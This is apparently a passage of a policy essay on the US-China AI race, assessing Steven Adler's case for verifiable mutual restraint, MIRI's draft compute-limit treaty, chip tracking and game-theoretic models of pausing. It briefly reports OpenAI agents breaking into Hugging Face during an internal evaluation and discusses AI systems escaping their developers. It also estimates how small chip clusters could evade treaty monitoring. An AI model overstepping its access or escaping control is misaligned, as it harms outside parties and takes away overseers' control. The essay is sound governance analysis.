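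US controls on American models don't stop Chinese companies from releasing capable models of their own. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, the first time it had restricted a frontier model rather than chips. It later removed the controls. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released several highly capable open models at almost the same time.

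Beijing may close this route itself. In July 2026 the Sinica Podcast discussed a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators were talking to large technology companies about tighter export controls on AI models and chips, including on transfers of model weights. Such controls would keep Chinese technology in China but leave both countries free to develop whatever they liked, so they would not be containment in Adler's sense.

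### Have the followers skipped safeguards?

Adler predicted only that not every developer would take Anthropic's precautions, so one careless developer is enough to prove him right. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade, which supports his prediction, though an American and a French company failed too.

Moonshot has been more careful than a reader of the essay might expect. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This suggests that Moonshot cares about more than catching up.

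The method also suits open-weight models. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, someone who downloads it can train the refusals away. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add, because the user has to find the material and train the model on it. Adler is right that nobody can enforce rules on a downloaded copy, but the developer can still decide what the model learns before release.

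The effect was small, however. The previous model had scored 33%. Without the filter, the new one would have gained 57.5 percentage points, and the filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Hacking skill seems to come largely from general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to improve. We can also learn little about biology, the subject of Adler's essay, from a filter for cyberattacks.

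Moonshot may not be the only Chinese developer taking more care. Thorbecke (2026) argues in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. If so, the rules Adler wants would have some support among the companies he expected to ignore them, although the most careless developer would still determine the level of risk.

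### Chip controls or cooperation

Dario Amodei drew a different lesson from R1, arguing within days of the crash that DeepSeek's progress made controls on chip exports more important. If China couldn't obtain enough advanced chips, the United States and its allies might be alone at the frontier for a time, and since AI can help build better AI, that lead might become lasting. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 he again opposed a ban on open models, calling such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned with limiting chip exports to China, preventing distillation, and testing all models, open and closed, more strictly.

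Adler and Amodei agree about testing. They differ over the lasting lead, which in effect puts a finish line back into the race.

A commentary on the site of the Institute for Law & AI rejects outright the case for racing. It doubts that China had caught up with the United States even after R1. If the two countries were neck and neck, it argues, racing would be against the rational self-interest of both. A government that expects to be permanently dominated if it loses has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before the race ends. Adler's argument doesn't depend on a close race, because a rival that is well behind can still acquire a dangerous capability later.

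Adler's own writing on chips supports only the narrow claim that fear of Nvidia distorts the debate. He has reported "widespread fear" among researchers and policy experts who publish work against Nvidia's interests, but he also wrote that he had found no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes him in its case for tighter controls, though his claim is compatible with several views on how many chips America should sell.

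### If being first did settle the matter

Superintelligence might provide the finish line that Adler says is missing. It could give the leader what strategists call a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that nobody else can resist. Being first would settle the matter if the United States could turn superintelligence into the power to stop China from following before China caught up. With the nine-month lead that Parekh gives, the United States would have less than nine months to do this, and a theft of the weights could leave it almost no time.

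IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt that this would work. Even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise another country's nuclear weapons before that country noticed and intervened. If AI improves very slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. If the improvement takes months to years, China will probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden leap might catch China off guard, but IAPS thinks such a leap would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

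So being first is most likely to be decisive if AI improves in a sudden leap. But a sudden leap would also give developers the least time to check that the system will do what they intend, and they would gain nothing from a superintelligence they can't control. Even if the leap succeeded, Adler's claim that being first is not enough would still hold, because the United States would still have to prevent China from building such a system. But the United States could then impose containment instead of negotiating it, which would make his case for cooperation much weaker.

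Adler writes that China might yield only if the United States took a truly dominant lead, and adds that such a lead is far from assured. A reader could accept both statements and conclude that the United States should race harder.

A reader commented on the essay that mutual containment really meant everyone on Earth committing not to create superintelligence, which would be hard to achieve. Adler replied that he wanted people who were going to race anyway to recognise how hard it would be to end the competition, and not to count something as a win when it isn't. He also wanted them to notice that what they would need to "win" would support cooperation too, so preventing the race might be more feasible than they thought.

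This is a good answer on verification. A winner would need to confirm that the loser had stopped, and two countries that agreed to stop together would need the same methods. It is less convincing about the dominant lead, which helps one side dictate terms but may also make the other more determined to catch up. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who fears a future in which Anthropic controls the most advanced AI forever. Liu thinks other companies would carry on if he slowed down, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". His post is an example of regretful racing on the Chinese side. One researcher can't speak for Beijing, but Liu responded to the prospect of American dominance by continuing to work.

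A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival down. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the AI safety laws under discussion in late 2025 would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. One proposal to sell advanced chips to China would have reduced the advantage to about twofold. By these figures, anyone mainly concerned with the lead should worry much more about chip sales than about safety laws.

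Adler's rules would cost money and delay releases, but the delays need not add up from one model to the next. If a company has to test each model for four weeks but keeps developing the next one meanwhile, every release comes four weeks later than it would have. A nine-month lead would therefore shrink only once, by about a tenth. It would shrink more if the company also had to keep the model from its own researchers during the tests, because they use each model to help build the next.

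## Agreements that rivals could check

In his essay on containment, Adler writes that even if the United States got ahead, China would have to yield verifiably, which means giving up the pursuit of powerful AI in a way the United States could confirm. Otherwise China might overtake American systems later, or lose control of its own AI while rushing to catch up. China would want the same assurance about American labs. Adler calls the methods that could provide this assurance "verifiable non-development" and considers them badly understudied.

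These methods are harder to devise than most safety checks. A company can show that it tested a model by handing over the results, but a country has no similar record to show that it isn't building AGI. Inspectors must look everywhere it could hide a project, and even if they find nothing, they may have missed one.

### What Adler proposes

Adler wants governments to invest heavily in this research and to write enforceable treaties. He told Frazier that they should set minimum safeguards, ideally verifiable ones, for companies as well as countries. His essay also calls for common international safety standards and for "hardening" the world so that powerful AI could do less damage. Hardening would also help an agreement. A country with well-protected power grids has less to fear from a secret hacking model, so its rival has less to gain by building one.

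When a reader doubted that China would ever yield, Adler suggested that both countries could agree to develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration, so neither would have to give it up altogether. They would still have to check for secret national projects, and also share know-how they now try to keep from each other.

Adler told Frazier that people should be able to trust an AI system's safety even if they distrust its developer. He argued that personal trust can't last because executives and circumstances change. Researchers therefore need to find techniques that keep AI systems under control, and everyone then has to use them. Getting everyone to use them will be easier if the techniques are cheap and outsiders can verify their use.

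Adler cites the treaties on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's sites, are a better model. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points to them in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

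Another reader of Adler's essay suggested that spying might help, because countries that already know much of what each other's labs are doing may find it easier to agree on some monitored data centres. This conflicts with Adler's wish for tighter security at the labs, since security that prevents theft also hides violations of an agreement. Inspections could ease the conflict if they showed how a country used its chips without exposing its models, but the tools for this still need work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 468* that the think tank IFP's 2026 advice to American policymakers included speeding up the development of verification technology.

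### Where cheating gains little

Adler's example of an easy agreement is to keep AI out of the inner loop of nuclear command and control. He thinks neither the US nor China has much to gain from giving an AI that power, and both have a great deal to lose. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a step towards this at their final meeting, when they agreed that humans, not AI, must control nuclear weapons. CEPA's *China the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* calls their agreement a surprise.

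ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with a former White House arms control official, treats the understanding as only a starting point, because AI is also starting to be used in early-warning systems. A president could rely on an AI system's warning of an attack and still comply with the understanding, as long as the president alone decided whether to launch.

Adler hopes that governments can make other problems resemble this one. That may be difficult, as his other nuclear example shows. A country gives up very little by keeping AI out of its own nuclear command, but it would give up a powerful weapon by renouncing an AI that could disrupt its rival's command.

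In the earlier two-lab example, checks can be enough if hurrying alone yields 3 points, because they give each lab the confidence it needs in its rival. If hurrying alone yields 5, a lab still gains by cheating, however much it trusts its rival.

Checks can deter this kind of cheating if the honest lab can respond. Suppose it discovers the cheating after a fraction *t* of the agreement's term and then hurries too. The cheater gets 5 before the discovery and 2 after it, an average of 2 + 3*t*. This is less than the 4 it would get by complying if *t* is below two-thirds.

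A penalty can have the same effect. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d* and fine it *F*, it expects 5 − *dF* points against a careful rival, which is less than the 4 points an honest lab earns only if *dF* exceeds 1. Inspectors who catch only one cheater in four would therefore need a fine of more than 4 points. Both calculations assume that the cheater can't gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices. If it could, neither a late response nor a fine would matter much.

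### Rules that apply before release

An agreement that covered only released models would miss what may be the riskiest period, when a developer's engineers first use a new model. Adler compares this with a carmaker driving a new car around its own lot, which mainly endangers its employees. But an AI system that escapes from its developer can harm people anywhere, and switching off the data centre would not stop it because it would no longer be running there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, without any public release.

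Checks could therefore begin before training. The Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, a December 2025 interview with Adler, covered the international rules and audits that might be needed before anyone trains a superintelligent model. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, auditors would have to examine the developer's plans, security and computing power, and someone would have to predict what the training might produce.

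An agreement would therefore have to define which training runs, internal uses, and releases it covers. It would need to name the inspectors and specify what they may see, how quickly they must report, and what happens to violators. It would also have to deal with countries that don't sign and models whose weights are already public.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes one such agreement in detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. This goes well beyond the minimum safeguards Adler discussed with Frazier.

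The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI.

The upper limit is low enough that the treaty would have banned training DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

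Enforcement would depend on tracking chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms to do some of the monitoring on the chips themselves.

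By a rough calculation, someone could use the 16 chips they may legally own to carry out a training run that requires approval without seeking it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper one. A hundred groups of 16 chips working together could reach the upper limit in about two weeks, though connections between distant sites would slow them down. Those chips would be worth about $50 million, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a government.

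Chips that left the factory before tracking began are a bigger gap. SemiAnalysis has estimated how many restricted Nvidia chips are already in China, which gives an indication of how many the first count could miss.

Better methods could also undermine a limit on computation. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, then after a little over four years a run at the upper limit would achieve what takes 100 times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Many people who would accept a limit on data centres might also refuse to restrict what scientists may study.

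The MIRI team admits that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments currently lack the will to sign. The team proposes building up to the full agreement in stages.

### How quickly rivals learn that the other has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), uses this exchange to introduce a mathematical model of the problem.

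In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's progress raises its own profits, lowers its rival's, and risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they race only up to a certain point. A firm keeps going as long as its own progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster over the same period. Past that point, each firm would stop if it saw its rival stop, and because both know this, neither goes further.

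A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped makes stopping riskier, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the other carries on and the danger continues. In one of the paper's examples, racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium when the average delay exceeds (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*). Here *λ* is the rate at which disaster threatens, *α* is how fast a firm's own progress increases its profits, *β* is how fast its rival's progress reduces them, and *r* measures the firm's impatience. Cooperation can survive longer delays when the technology is more dangerous or the firms are more patient.

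Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

Speeding up detection can make matters worse unless it becomes fast enough. Suppose the firms have agreed to stop on a certain date. If news travels slowly, a firm that waits to see whether its rival has stopped prolongs the danger for a long time, so it may as well stop on the date. If news travels somewhat faster, waiting prolongs the danger less, and both firms may wait. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels faster still, because the rival will then soon notice and follow.

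In one numerical example, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is the type that would stop, and one unit of time is the average time a race would last before disaster. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, an immediate joint stop is still possible. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, a firm does better by stopping first. The required trust is so low because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing here. These values are illustrative, not measurements of real companies.

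The result means that a modest improvement in monitoring could upset a fragile agreement. Clark draws the broader lesson that AI companies need ways to share and verify information about their progress, as in nuclear arms control. But *Racing to Ruin* assumes that monitoring reports can be late but never false, and it uses trust to mean confidence that a rival would respond to a stop, not confidence in the rival's honesty. The result therefore doesn't cover a rival that only pretends to stop, which governments also have to worry about.

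A later paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to Adler's concern about internal use. In their model, the firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Rules on internal models could therefore help with the race as well as with accidents.

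### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an AI treaty and then break it. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and would benefit from slowing the leader.

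They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can do legal work and help with a phishing attack on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They note that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument.

This objection is strong against a treaty about how people use AI, but weaker against a limit on training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, and inspectors can look for those. Dodge and Hochberg prefer export controls that keep chips and chipmaking tools away from China. But export controls also require governments to know where chips go, so the smuggling that Dodge and Hochberg cite as a problem for a treaty is also a problem for their own policy.

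One advantage of export controls is that they don't require the United States to hold back. If China secretly broke a treaty that America kept, America could lose its entire lead, whereas smuggling past export controls would only shrink it. A treaty would therefore need to let each side resume development quickly if it caught the other cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical example, the Treaty of Versailles, shows that enforcement can also be a weakness. Other countries knew that Germany was breaking the treaty and did nothing effective about it, so better inspections would not have helped much. An AI agreement would need consequences that governments are prepared to impose, perhaps automatic ones, so that they don't depend on anyone having the courage to act during a crisis.

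China's government might also sign the deal in good faith and still struggle to enforce it. Local officials may want to protect a successful company, and a company may hide work from both Beijing and foreign inspectors. The deal would therefore need to give inspectors access to individual data centres, rather than rely only on the government's promise.

Frazier raised the related objection that if both countries gave up AGI, China might win the competition to spread today's AI around the world through its open models. Adler replied that this assumes the United States could otherwise have won safely. He thinks building systems smarter than any human would be very risky even without a foreign rival. His reply will persuade people who share his view of the danger, but someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will still see giving up AGI as a large sacrifice.

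### Would China agree at all?

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary raised a simpler objection, that China will not pause. Few people expect either country to stop while the other continues. But until someone offers China an agreement that also binds the United States, nobody can know whether China would stop under it.

China has shown some signs of interest. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay is not official policy, and Dodge and Hochberg would see it as another attempt to slow America down. Accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be much better evidence of sincerity,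 because China would have to give something up.

Support has also grown in the United States. In September 2026 Amodei argued for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. Fudenberg and Koh also describe an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics say government intervention could mainly protect the profits of today's leading firms.

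The letter's request is easier to defend than an immediate pause and is close to Adler's call for research on verification. Governments can develop inspection tools without first deciding whether they trust China, and the tools would be useful even if negotiations took years.

### Countries outside the deal

An agreement between the United States and China would leave everyone else free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a deal between the two countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most countries to join if the two powers offer security and access to AI infrastructure and sanction those that refuse. Controlling chips would help, since a newcomer would have trouble obtaining thousands of them unnoticed. Countries that joined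 would still be accepting limits written largely by the two that were furthest ahead.

Sanctions may not stop a determined government, and some plans rely on force. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published Plan A, a roadmap for delaying superintelligence that involves both the United States and China. Kokotajlo discussed it on Lawfare's podcast under the title *AI 2040*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the project's 2026 work outlines how threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation. Large data centres are hard to hide or move, so the threat could deter a major project. It would do little against small groups of hidden chips, and carrying it out against a country with nuclear weapons could start a war.
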